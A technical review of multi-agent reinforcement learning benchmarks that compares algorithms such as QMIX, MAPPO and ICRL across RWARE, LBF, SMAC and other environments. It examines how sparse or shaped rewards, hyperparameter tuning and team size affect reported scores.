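| Scenario | IQL | IA2C | IPPO | MADDPG | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE, tiny map, 2 robots | 0.28 | 8.18 | 20.22 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 8.38 | 21.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| RWARE, tiny map, 4 robots | 0.72 | 26.34 | 31.82 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 32.50 | 49.42 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
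| RWARE, small map, 4 robots | 0.14 | 6.54 | 19.78 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 10.30 | 27.00 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| LBF, 8 × 8, 2 agents, 2 items, forced cooperation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| LBF, 15 × 15, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LBF, 15 × 15, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
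| LBF, 15 × 15, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| MPE, Speaker-Listener | −18.36 | −12.60 | −13.10 | −13.56 | −30.40 | −10.71 | −10.68 | −15.95 | −11.56 |
| MPE, Spread | −132.63 | −134.43 | −133.86 | −141.70 | −204.31 | −129.90 | −133.54 | −131.03 | −126.62 |
| MPE, Adversary | 9.38 | 12.12 | 12.17 | 8.97 | 8.05 | 12.06 | 11.30 | 9.28 | 9.67 |
| MPE, Predator-Prey | 22.18 | 17.44 | 19.44 | 12.50 | 8.72 | 19.95 | 18.52 | 24.50 | 31.18 |

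The algorithms' results differ most on RWARE, which is labelled "sparse reward". Each delivery earns a reward of 1, so a team's return equals its number of deliveries. On the tiny map with four robots, MAPPO's team made about 49 deliveries per 500-timestep episode, while QMIX's team averaged 0.30, or about one delivery every three episodes. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that value decomposition needs fairly dense rewards, because an algorithm cannot learn how to divide the team's value among the agents when that value is almost always zero.

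The sample budgets weaken this conclusion, since all four off-policy algorithms failed in RWARE and all four had a tenth of the experience given to the on-policy algorithms. More experience does not guarantee success, since COMA failed with the full budget. MAPPO probably did not need all of it. Its return averaged 40.17 over all of training on the tiny map with four robots, so it must have begun making deliveries within roughly the first seven million steps. By the same calculation, IA2C could have started as late as about 25 million steps, so it might have done as badly as QMIX if it had also been limited to four million.

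Besides its sparse rewards, RWARE can be difficult because the robots need to coordinate. With two robots on the tiny map, IPPO and MAPPO scored almost the same, but with four robots MAPPO scored far higher. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots get stuck in the narrow corridors unless they coordinate, while two rarely get stuck.

LBF is labelled "coordination", but IQL did better in the scenario that always requires the whole team to lift together. It had a perfect score on the 8 × 8 grid, where both agents must lift every food item together, and scored 0.17 on the 15 × 15 grid with three agents, where the rules do not force the whole team to lift every item. Rare reward is therefore a more likely cause of the low score than the need to lift together, because the larger grid has 225 squares instead of 64 and agents that wander at random reach food much less often. Poor hyperparameters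 are an unlikely cause, because the algorithms were tuned on the 15 × 15 scenario.

However, these two scenarios differ in more than grid size, and the two with four agents suggest another effect. Both of those use the same grid, but when the number of food items rose from three to five, IQL's score fell from 0.54 to 0.22 and MAPPO's from 0.96 to 0.70. More food should make the first reward easier to find, but the return measures how much of the food the team clears, and five items take more walking than three. A large grid can therefore lower the score both because the team sees fewer rewards while learning and because even a well-trained team needs longer to collect everything.

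MPE is labelled "non-stationarity", but its scores differ little between independent and centralised learning. In Spread, IPPO and MAPPO differ by 0.32, and their 95% confidence intervals are wider than ±3. In Adversary, IPPO is slightly ahead. MAPPO leads in Speaker-Listener, but its centralised critic can see the goal and the listener cannot, so hidden information would explain the gap as well as non-stationarity would. Non-stationarity may still affect both methods equally, because MAPPO's agents also change while their teammates are learning.

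The gap between QMIX (31.18) and VDN (24.50) is much larger in Predator-Prey. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that QMIX's more flexible decomposition helps when rewards depend on complicated interactions that make the environment non-stationary. But IQL, which uses no decomposition and learns from outdated experience of its teammates, averaged 22.18, higher than any on-policy method. If non-stationarity were the main difficulty here, IQL should have been among the worst.

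The "large action space" label given to SMAC does not predict which of its scenarios are hard. MAA2C won 99% of its battles in 3s5z, where the team has about 1.5 billion joint actions, but none in 3s_vs_5z, where three agents with 11 actions each have 1,331 joint actions.

### A wider comparison in 2025

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has relied too much on SMAC and Google Research Football. Both pit the team against scripted opponents, so algorithms may have become good at beating those opponents instead of at cooperating. The new comparison uses 21 scenarios without opponents, drawn from LBF, RWARE and Spread, and from three sources not in the 2020 comparison: Overcooked, Pressure Plate and PettingZoo.

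- In Pressure Plate, agents stand on plates to hold doors open so that their teammates can reach a treasure chest.
- PettingZoo is a collection of games, from which they took three with images as observations. In Pistonball, a row of pistons rolls a ball to the left; in Cooperative Pong, two paddles keep a ball in play; and in Entombed Cooperative, two agents descend through a changing maze.

Four of the 11 algorithms (QMIX, MAA2C, MAPPO and COMA) were in the 2020 comparison. QPLEX loosens the constraint on QMIX's mixer so it can represent more kinds of joint value. HAPPO is related to MAPPO but gives each agent its own network, and MAT-DEC uses a transformer as its critic. The other four add an exploration bonus to an older method: EMC rewards curiosity, MASER sets subgoals, EOI encourages agents to behave differently from one another, and CDS does the same while letting them share useful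 experience.

This time all algorithms trained for the same number of timesteps on each task: 10 million in LBF and Spread, 40 million in RWARE, 5 million in PettingZoo, 20 million in Pressure Plate, and 40 or 100 million in Overcooked, depending on the kitchen. Each ran with five seeds. Papadopoulos and colleagues did little tuning, taking the newer methods' settings from the papers that introduced them and using a software library's defaults for the four older ones.

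The next table gives their normalised scores, averaged over the scenarios of each environment. Higher is better.

| Algorithm | LBF | RWARE | Spread | PettingZoo | Overcooked | Pressure Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| QPLEX | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| MAA2C | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| MAPPO | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
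| HAPPO | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| MAT-DEC | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| COMA | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| EOI | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| EMC | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| CDS | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

EOI, EMC and MASER often did worse than the methods they extend, even though they had achieved leading results on SMAC or football and their exploration bonuses should help most when rewards are rare. On a 20 × 20 LBF grid with five agents, EOI scored 0.03, while MAA2C, which it extends, scored 0.78. On an 8 × 8 grid with three agents, MASER and EMC both scored 0, while their base methods, QMIX and QPLEX, scored 0.94 and 0.63 respectively. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, the team trained with MAA2C delivered about 14 soups per episode, and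 the teams trained with MASER and EMC delivered none. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that MASER and EMC fail because they use Q-values to guide exploration, and these values are misleading until the team has found some rewards. EMC also took much longer to train, averaging 19 days in RWARE compared with nine hours for MAA2C.

CDS was an exception among the exploration methods. On RWARE's tiny map with four robots, it scored 27.37, compared with 17.1 for MAPPO and 11.73 for QPLEX, which CDS builds on. HAPPO and MAT-DEC also did well in RWARE, but all three were weak in LBF, where MAA2C was the best. Both environments have sparse rewards, so sparsity alone doesn't predict which algorithm will do well. The results may differ because a single robot can complete a delivery in RWARE, whereas these LBF scenarios require several agents to act at once.

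In some scenarios, every algorithm failed. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring, the best average return after 100 million timesteps was 0.13, or about one soup in 150 episodes. In Spread, QPLEX was the best method with four agents and the worst with eight, so a ranking from one scenario may not hold in others from the same environment.

### A second look at forced cooperation

Papadopoulos and colleagues used the forced-cooperation variant in all seven of their LBF scenarios, including some with three agents. In 2020, no algorithm had learned this variant with three or more agents. Four of the new scenarios have two items each and differ mainly in grid and team size, so their scores can be compared with how rare the reward is. The third column below extends the earlier estimate for random play, which assumes that agents are scattered over the grid and that there is one item, away from the walls.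 A second item would roughly double each figure.

| Grid | Agents | Estimated joint lifts in 10 million random steps | MAA2C | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 2 | 160 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 8 × 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 9 × 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 11 × 11 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the last three rows, three agents must lift each item together, and the scores collapse as the grid grows, even though the agents can see further on the 11 × 11 grid than on the smaller ones. The team and the number of items stay the same, so these results are stronger evidence that rare reward causes the failures than the 2020 scores are. QPLEX's score of 0.60 ± 0.49 on the 9 × 9 grid is what we would expect if three of five runs solved the scenario and two learned nothing. That pattern suggests that success depends on whether a run happens to find the reward.

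MAA2C's success on the 8 × 8 grid also shows that forced cooperation among three agents is possible with these algorithms. MAA2C had half as many timesteps as in 2020, so extra timesteps cannot explain its success.

On much larger grids, MAA2C scored 0.78 with five agents, 0.71 with seven and 0.52 with eight. These scores seem to contradict the table, but the items in these scenarios cannot have required the whole team, despite the variant's name. An item has only four adjacent squares, so at most four agents can lift it together, and Papoudakis and colleagues advise using this mode with no more than four.

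Papadopoulos and colleagues dispute the earlier conclusion that value decomposition needs dense rewards. Their LBF results support them, since QMIX and QPLEX both learned at least one scenario in which rewards are very rare. They also cite Pressure Plate, but by their own description each agent receives a reward at every timestep based on its distance from its plate, so the reward is dense. In RWARE, QPLEX scored 11.73, with an interval of almost 11 either way, and QMIX still scored 0 with the same 40 million timesteps as MAPPO. These were the "hard" versions, with half as many requests, so they do not repeat the 2020 test exactly, but QMIX's score makes it unlikely that it had failed in that test only for lack of experience.

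### How tuning can pass for difficulty

A well-known algorithm may fail in a scenario that isn't hard if its settings are poor. In SMAC's corridor scenario, six agents fight 24 enemies. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) reports that QMIX won 0% of these battles before tuning and 100% afterwards. In the 2020 comparison it had won 53%. Depending on which result is used, corridor could seem impossible, moderately hard or solved.

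Tuning had similar effects in other scenarios that SMAC classes as "super hard". QMIX's win rate rose from 0% to 93% in 6h_vs_8z, from 3% to 93% in 3s5z_vs_3s6z and from 56% to 100% in 27m_vs_30m. Hu and colleagues tuned these settings separately for each scenario, so the results show QMIX at its best. They also searched for one general set of settings, using only two scenarios, and with it QMIX still won 100% of games in corridor, 84% in 6h_vs_8z and 75% in 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

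They tested several of the changes one at a time:

- The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes of the network's weights. Replacing the usual one, RMSProp, with another called Adam was enough to raise the win rate in corridor by 100% when eight copies of the game supplied experience in parallel.
- QMIX starts with random actions and gradually makes fewer of them. Spreading this decline over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate by 38% in 6h_vs_8z and 23% in 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but with a million steps learning collapsed.
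- Wider networks, with 256 units per layer instead of 64, added 18% in 3s5z_vs_3s6z.
- A replay buffer of 5,000 episodes gave more stable learning than one of 20,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to experience going out of date faster when several agents learn together.

Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that exploration was the bottleneck in SMAC's hardest scenarios. The improvement from the longer period of random actions supports this for 6h_vs_8z. But in corridor, the improvement came from a different optimiser, which gave the agents no new incentive to explore.

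Tuning can also make a new algorithm appear to solve a difficulty. Several papers had proposed variants of QMIX that loosen its constraint, and each reported better results than QMIX on SMAC. Hu and colleagues noticed that the variants also differed in their optimisers, network sizes and other details. One of them, LICA, had a critic with almost 30 million parameters, which they cut to 389,000. After they tuned all the methods with the same kind of search, QMIX averaged 94.9% on the hard and super-hard scenarios. Its variants Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX averaged between 90.5% and 92.7%, and even the simpler VDN reached 91.2%. The earlier gains were therefore weak evidence that SMAC requires a more flexible decomposition. In a later version of the paper, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that their tuned QMIX has become a widely used baseline.

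Parameter sharing has effects of a similar size. In the 2020 comparison, MAPPO won 73% of battles in SMAC's MMM2 when its agents shared a network and none when each had its own. In RWARE's small warehouse, IPPO's return was 19.78 with sharing and 5.78 without. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that a shared network learns from every agent's experience, which helps most when rewards are sparse. A low score without sharing may therefore reflect how little experience each network received.

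The same doubts apply to the exploration methods in the 2025 comparison. MASER's settings differ from QMIX's in the optimiser, reward scaling and number of episodes per update (one instead of 32), so its exploration bonus is not the only possible reason for its zeros in LBF. Papadopoulos and colleagues defend these settings because tuning made no significant difference in preliminary tests and the original papers recommend them for challenging tasks. But researchers usually choose a method's settings for the benchmarks in their own paper, and MASER and EMC were tested on SMAC. The results show that these methods cannot be moved to other environments without adjustment, but they are weaker evidence that exploration bonuses do not help there.

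In the image-based games, the choice of image-processing network also affects scores. MAA2C scored 990.83 in Pistonball with a pretrained network and 846.74 with one trained from scratch.

### Why a score gap does not identify its cause

Faster software makes some of these problems easier to address. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, rewrote common environments and algorithms to run entirely on GPUs. Their system completed 1,024 training runs of QMIX on an MPE scenario in 198 seconds, whereas an older library took 70 minutes to complete one. Researchers can therefore run more seeds and search more widely for good settings. Using ten seeds per scenario, Rutherford and colleagues found that PPO methods clearly outperformed Q-learning across nine scenarios from SMAX (their remake of SMAC), five from Overcooked and two from MPE. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), which introduces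 a new set of environments, takes all its algorithms from the same library, so differences between codebases cannot distort its comparison of MAPPO, IPPO and a form of Q-learning combined with VDN.

More runs make a score gap more certain but do not show what causes it. QMIX does well in much of SMAC and fails in RWARE, but the two environments differ in how often rewards arrive, how far agents can see, which actions they have and whether opponents attack them. Any of these differences, or several together, could be responsible. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards and large observations may explain the failures in RWARE, but their comparison cannot separate the two.

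Averages across environments can also mislead. Papoudakis and colleagues rescale the results in each scenario so that the worst algorithm gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Spread, COMA did so badly that all the other algorithms scored between 0.81 and 1. Without COMA, MADDPG would drop from 0.81 to 0 and IPPO from 0.91 to 0.52, even though the agents' behavior would be the same.

A more informative design changes one property of a scenario and keeps the rest fixed. *Coordination Matters* (2026) does this in STAT, an environment where agents divide tasks among themselves. Its nine versions vary the size of the area, the number of tasks or the number of agents, while the rules for taking on a task stay the same. The paper also identifies pairs of policies that get similar results but coordinate differently, so two teams with equal scores may have solved a scenario in different ways.

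## Changing the reward: dense, sparse and win-only versions of the same task

A researcher can change which events earn points while keeping a scenario's map, units, observations and actions the same. In SMAC, this change alone can take a standard algorithm from winning nearly every battle to winning none.

### Three rewards for the same battle

SMAC experiments use three main rewards. The table gives the values listed in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2025).

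| Event | Dense | Semi-sparse | Win-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy loses health | + the health lost | 0 | 0 |
| An ally loses health | − the health lost | 0 | 0 |
| An enemy dies | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| An ally dies | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| The team wins | +200 | +200 | +1 |
| The team loses | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An untrained team loses almost every battle, so early learning depends on whether the reward distinguishes bad losses from better ones. In 3m, three marines fight three others. Under the semi-sparse reward, a team that loses after killing two enemies gets a return of 2 × 10 − 3 × 5 = 5, while a team that loses without killing any gets −15, so the agents can learn that the first attempt was better. The dense reward also distinguishes between losses with no kills but different amounts of damage. With the win-only reward, all these losses earn −1.

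In some papers, a loss earns 0 instead of −1. This can matter when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of −1 after 20 timesteps is worth about −0.82 at the start of the battle, and the same penalty after 60 timesteps is worth about −0.55. A team that has never won can therefore improve its discounted return by losing more slowly, for example by running away. Giving 0 for a loss removes this incentive.

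Papers use "sparse" to describe different rewards. Han and colleagues call the semi-sparse reward "sparse" and the win-only reward "super sparse", while *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses "sparse" for a win-only reward. *FoX* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that its exploration method beat leading algorithms on "sparse" SMAC, but according to Han and colleagues, the rewards in those tests were only partly sparse. Win rates from two papers on "sparse" SMAC may therefore come from different tasks, even when the map is the same.

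### From dense to win-only reward

In an early direct comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each algorithm on three SMAC maps, once with the dense reward and once with only a reward of +1 for a win. They compared plain QMIX, QMIX with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, and QMIX combined with their own exploration method, CMAE. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

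| Map | Reward | QMIX | QMIX with novelty bonus | CMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | Dense | 97.9 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| 3m | Win-only | 0.0 | 11.7 | 47.7 |
| 2m_vs_1z | Dense | 97.1 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| 2m_vs_1z | Win-only | 0.0 | 19.8 | 44.3 |
| 3s_vs_5z | Dense | 75.0 | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| 3s_vs_5z | Win-only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The size of the action space and the coordination that the battle requires did not change, so neither can explain QMIX's fall from 97.9% to 0% on 3m. CMAE recovered about half of the loss, though its results on this map varied widely between runs (standard deviation of 35 percentage points).

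CMAE relies on the idea that the reward usually depends on a small part of the state. In Push-Box, for example, two agents push a heavy box across a 15 × 15 grid. There are about 11.4 million (225³) combinations of positions for the agents and the box, but only the box's 225 positions matter for the reward. CMAE counts how often the team has seen each value of such small parts, picks a rarely seen one as a shared goal, and trains separate exploration policies to reach it. When Liu and colleagues made CMAE explore the full state instead, its win rate on win-only 3m fell to 9.4%, close to that of the simple novelty bonus.

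An experiment by Jo and colleagues helps explain why a simple bonus does so little. They trained agents on a SMAC map with novelty as the only reward. When they counted combinations of all the agents' observations, the bonus hardly changed during training, as one would expect if almost every combination is new. When they counted each agent's observations separately, the bonus dropped quickly. Neither count clearly distinguished rarely tried team formations from common ones. FoX therefore counts formations, which it builds from the differences between agents' observations.

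A score of zero also depends on when training stops. Liu and colleagues tested three grid tasks that rewarded the team only for finishing: Push-Box and two tasks in which agents hold doors open for each other. Within three million timesteps, CMAE solved all three, while two earlier exploration methods, EITI and EDTI, scored zero. The earlier methods reached 80% success after between 160 and 448 million timesteps.

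Sparse rewards may not fully explain their early zeros either. By default, EITI and EDTI collect 16,384 timesteps between updates, so they can make only about 180 updates in three million timesteps. They still scored close to zero in that time when Liu and colleagues added small rewards for approaching the doors, switches or wall.

### Methods that need some reward to start with

Han and colleagues ran a stricter test of methods designed for sparse rewards. They used the win-only reward on five SMAC maps, and rewarded agents only for completing subtasks or the whole task in three MPE scenarios, with five seeds each. QMIX, IPPO and COMA failed to learn. MASER and FoX, which had done well with partly sparse rewards in their original papers, struggled. HMASD, which learns reusable skills, was the strongest earlier method, but Han and colleagues' own method, Influence Scope of Agents (ISA), did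 better. On 2s_vs_1sc, ISA was 56% ahead of the best competitor after 1.6 million timesteps. That map has only 49 joint actions, so the size of its action space can hardly explain why standard algorithms fail there.

The comparison with CMAE is less reliable because Han and colleagues copied its SMAC results from the original paper instead of rerunning the method. Liu and colleagues warn that results from different versions of StarCraft are not directly comparable. They also used a reward of 0 for a loss instead of −1.

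ISA first estimates which state variables each agent can affect. It holds the teammates' actions fixed, lets one agent act at random, and measures how much knowing the agent's action reduces uncertainty about the change in each variable. In 3m, an agent affects its own position and the enemies' health, but has little effect on its teammates' positions. ISA then gives the agent a novelty bonus only for the variables it can affect. A version that counted novelty over the whole state failed to learn.

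After the team wins its first battle, ISA stores the final state as a goal and rewards the agents for getting closer to it. The agents then get frequent feedback even though the environment still rewards only wins, so the difficult part is finding the first win.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggested that MASER got zeros in LBF because its Q-values are misleading until the team has found some reward, and its failure here fits that explanation. The semi-sparse reward gives feedback whenever an enemy dies, but a team trained with the win-only reward may never receive any.

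### Learning from lost battles

Agents can learn something useful before their first win. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a goal, "reduce the enemies' total health to zero", instead of a reward. The comparison algorithms received 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. All the algorithms trained for 50 million timesteps in SMAX, the faster remake of SMAC, with five seeds per map. The table shows the highest average win rate, in percent, that each algorithm reached at any point in training.

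| Map | Goal-reaching method (ICRL) | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 94 | 36 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 8m | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 100 | 0 | 0 |

MAPPO's score on 3m has a standard deviation of 49 points, so two or three lucky runs could account for the whole average, as with QPLEX in LBF. On 2s3z, Nimonkar and colleagues also tested MASER and a similar method, LAGMA, which won 1% and 0% of battles respectively. In their original papers, both methods received rewards for events short of a win.

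The goal-reaching method, ICRL, gets its training signal from what happened after each action, whether or not the team won. Suppose that the enemies still have 60 points of health at the end of a lost battle. The battle is a failed attempt to reach 0, but it is also a successful attempt to reach 60. This idea is called hindsight relabelling, and ICRL applies it as follows:

1. It takes one agent's observation o and action a from a stored battle, together with an outcome g that the team reached some time later, such as the enemies' total health.
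2. It takes other outcomes at random from the stored battles.
3. It trains two networks, φ for observations and actions and ψ for outcomes, to pick out the outcome that actually followed. They do this through a score that is higher when the two outputs are close together, f(o, a, g) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖.
4. It trains the policy to choose actions with a high score for a given goal. During play, that goal is always zero enemy health.

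The main part of the training loss in step 3 is

−log [ exp f(o, a, g) / Σⱼ exp f(o, a, gⱼ) ],

where the sum covers the true outcome and the random ones. After enough training, exp f(o, a, g) is proportional to the discounted chance of reaching g after taking action a. Thousands of lost battles can teach the networks which actions lead to lower enemy health, even if none of the battles ended at zero.

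Nimonkar and colleagues looked at the policies during training on 2s3z. At first the agents fled to the edge of the map and died there. Later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies, and after four million timesteps they were retreating between shots and concentrating their fire. According to the paper, the agents had tried several strategies by two million timesteps without winning once. In another experiment on the same map, ICRL's average win rate was already 8% after one million timesteps, so some runs evidently won sooner.

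This progress does not come from more random behaviour. On 2s3z, Nimonkar and colleagues added noise to MAPPO's actions or network weights, or rewarded it for acting less predictably, and it still never won. Relabelling was not sufficient either. After eight million timesteps, a simpler relabelling method had no wins, while ICRL had a win rate of 82%. A version of ICRL that replaced the two networks in step 3 with one reached 31%.

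The comparison slightly favors ICRL, however, because its goal is defined by enemy health, which is also what the dense reward is largely based on. This gives ICRL a hint about what matters in the battle, which MAPPO doesn't get. Nimonkar and colleagues tested whether ICRL needs this hint by replacing the goal with a complete set of observations in which every enemy had zero health and all other values came from an arbitrary earlier battle. ICRL did even better, so it does not need a person to single out enemy health. It still receives an example of the desired outcome, whereas the other algorithms have to find one through exploration.

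The same paper also tests ICRL on the simulated robots of MaBrax. The team succeeds at each timestep the robot spends within half a metre of a target, which is placed up to ten metres away. Out of 1,000 timesteps, ICRL kept an ant-like robot near the target for 271 and a two-legged "half-cheetah" for 902, compared with 7 and 0 for IPPO. ICRL kept a humanoid robot near the target for only 3.

A single-agent version of the method, which controlled all the joints with one policy, scored 235 with the ant and 903 with the half-cheetah. The reward is just as sparse for one agent as for several, so IPPO's failure is weak evidence that coordination is hard in these tasks.

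### Why random battles can be easier

SMACv2 randomises the units' types and starting positions. With a win-only reward it can be easier than SMAC, although researchers generally consider it harder. MAPPO never won on four of the five fixed maps above, yet Nimonkar and colleagues found that it learned in SMACv2, and in battles with five agents it ended with a higher average win rate than ICRL. They suspect that the randomness makes agents explore more widely. It may also help that an untrained team sometimes starts with a favourable match-up and wins by luck, which gives it a first reward to learn from.

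Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) found something similar in *Wonder Wins Ways*. They rewarded agents only for the outcome of SMACv2 battles, and MAPPO won 61% of five-against-five battles with Protoss units and 44% with Zerg units. QMIX won 60% and 39%, although it won no battles on the fixed 3m map with a win-only reward in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The maps, training times and software differ, so these results do not isolate the effect of randomness, but they suggest that changing the reward can change how scenarios rank by difficulty.

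### Intermediate rewards in kitchens, football and grids

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps. In Overcooked, a team earns 20 points for delivering a soup, but first it has to fill a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and pick up the soup. Researchers often add 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when a soup needs one and 5 for picking up the soup. They then phase these points out, so that the reward at training step t is

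r = r_delivery + λₜ · r_shaping,

where λₜ falls from 1 to 0. By the end of training, the agents are learning only from deliveries. A good final score therefore reflects the real task, but it does not show that the agents could have discovered the recipe without help. Phasing out the points also changes the reward function during training, which adds a source of drift that has nothing to do with teammates.

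Google Research Football offers a similar choice of rewards. With the "scoring" reward, a team gets +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. The "checkpoint" reward adds 0.1 the first time in an episode that the team has the ball in each of ten zones progressively closer to the opponents' goal. A team that carries the ball through every zone but never scores therefore earns 1, the same as for a goal under the scoring reward. This means that returns under the two rewards are not comparable, and neither return can replace a count of goals.

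Because each checkpoint pays only once, the team cannot collect points by moving back and forth. Rewards based on distance can prevent this too. ISA's bonus for approaching a stored goal g has the form

d(s, g) − d(s′, g),

where d is the distance to the goal, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. If one adds up this bonus over an episode, everything cancels except the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. Walking away and coming back earns nothing.

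*Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose the goals. Before training, the model is given a description of the task and writes short programs that recognise useful intermediate states, such as an agent standing on the switch that opens a door. The agents then receive a bonus for approaching these states. The method needs fewer than three requests to the language model per task.

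Qu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a walker on a line that steps right with probability p and left otherwise. On average, it needs N/(2p − 1) steps to get N places to the right. For ten places and p = 0.55, that is 100 steps. If every place along the way is a subgoal, their formula gives about 34 steps.

In SMAC and SMACv2, the method reportedly matched or beat QMIX trained with the dense reward, although the environment rewarded the method only for wins. Its agents still had frequent feedback, because the language model supplied the task knowledge that a designer would otherwise put into the reward. A method like this can do well in a sparse-reward scenario without being better than others at exploring without guidance.

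### Training on one reward and reporting another

Pan and colleagues trained agents on sparse rewards but measured their final performance with the benchmarks' original dense rewards, to compare them fairly with algorithms that were not designed for very sparse rewards. The choice of evaluation reward affects their results in VMAS, a set of simulated robot tasks, because they report average reward there. It doesn't affect their SMACv2 results, which are win rates and are calculated without using the reward.

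In the VMAS task Balance, agents have to carry an object to a goal region. They trained with a large reward for getting it there and little or nothing on the way. MAPPO scored 60.3 on its own and 67.3 with the curiosity method the paper introduces. These scores use a dense reward, which also gives credit for partial progress, so they do not show how often either team reached the goal, the outcome the sparse reward was meant to test.

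The paper also compares agents trained on dense and sparse rewards. The dense-trained agents did slightly worse on all three tasks. In Balance, the curiosity method scored 65.6 after dense training and 67.3 after sparse training. It is unclear which reward these scores measure. The paper describes the experiment as a test with sparse rewards, but the sparse-trained agents' scores are identical to those in the main results, which were measured with the dense reward according to its appendix. The differences are also small. In Passage, dense training lowered the curiosity method's score by 4 points, about the same as the spread reported for this method elsewhere in the paper.

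### What a shaped reward adds and removes

The best argument for shaping is that it lets researchers study difficulties other than sparse rewards, such as the tactic of scattering stronger enemies in 3s_vs_5z. With the dense reward, the algorithms tested by Liu and colleagues won between 75% and 95% of these battles, so researchers could use the map to compare them on that tactic. With the win-only reward they all scored zero, which made the comparison impossible. Shaping also saves computing time, since a team that receives no useful feedback can use up its whole training budget without learning anything.

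The main objection is that a shaped reward contains part of the solution. A team that earns points for every bit of damage does not have to discover that attacking is useful. Nimonkar and colleagues also argue that dense rewards can confine agents to solutions that people already know. Suppose the best tactic on a map is to sacrifice one marine as a decoy. Under the dense reward in the table above, the team would lose 50 points for losing a marine with 45 health. The 200 points for winning would more than make up for this, but a team that has not yet won with the tactic experiences only the penalty. Liu and colleagues add that good intermediate rewards may be difficult or impossible to design in many real applications, in which case results with shaped rewards are little help in predicting how an algorithm would do.

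SMAC's default dense reward can almost completely hide differences in how well algorithms explore. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues on the 3m map, all five algorithms won 97–99% of battles with the dense reward, but only 0–48% with the win-only reward. A high score with the default reward is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm can cope with sparse rewards.

The win-only reward can exaggerate the problem just as much. QMIX can learn to coordinate three marines, but it scores zero on win-only 3m, as would an algorithm that cannot coordinate them. Researchers could tell these cases apart by reporting win rates on the same map with each of the three rewards, and the number of runs that won at least one battle during training. If a run never won, the team had no reward to learn from. If it won repeatedly but did not improve, there must be another cause, such as a failure to coordinate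 or the way the algorithm divides credit among the agents.

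## Changing the size of the team and the action space

Researchers can also keep the reward fixed and change the number of agents or the number of actions available to each. In experiments, scores often hold steady or even rise as a team grows. Papers usually express the effect of these changes as the number of joint actions, |A|ⁿ, which grows exponentially with the number of agents, n. Judged by that number alone, almost any large team would look impossible to train.

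### Three ways to count actions

The number of actions per agent determines how many options one agent has to compare, and the number of joint actions is how many combinations the team could choose. Many of those combinations have practically the same effect, so the number that matter can be far smaller.

Each agent in SMAC has six actions plus one per enemy, according to the formula in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The six are four moves, "stop" and "no-op", which does nothing and is only for dead units. In 27m_vs_30m, 27 marines fight 30, so each agent has 36 actions and the team has 36²⁷, or about 10⁴², joint actions. By comparison, the three agents in MPE's Spread have five actions each and 125 joint actions.

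| Scenario | Agents | Actions per agent | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, Spread | 3 | 5 | 125 |
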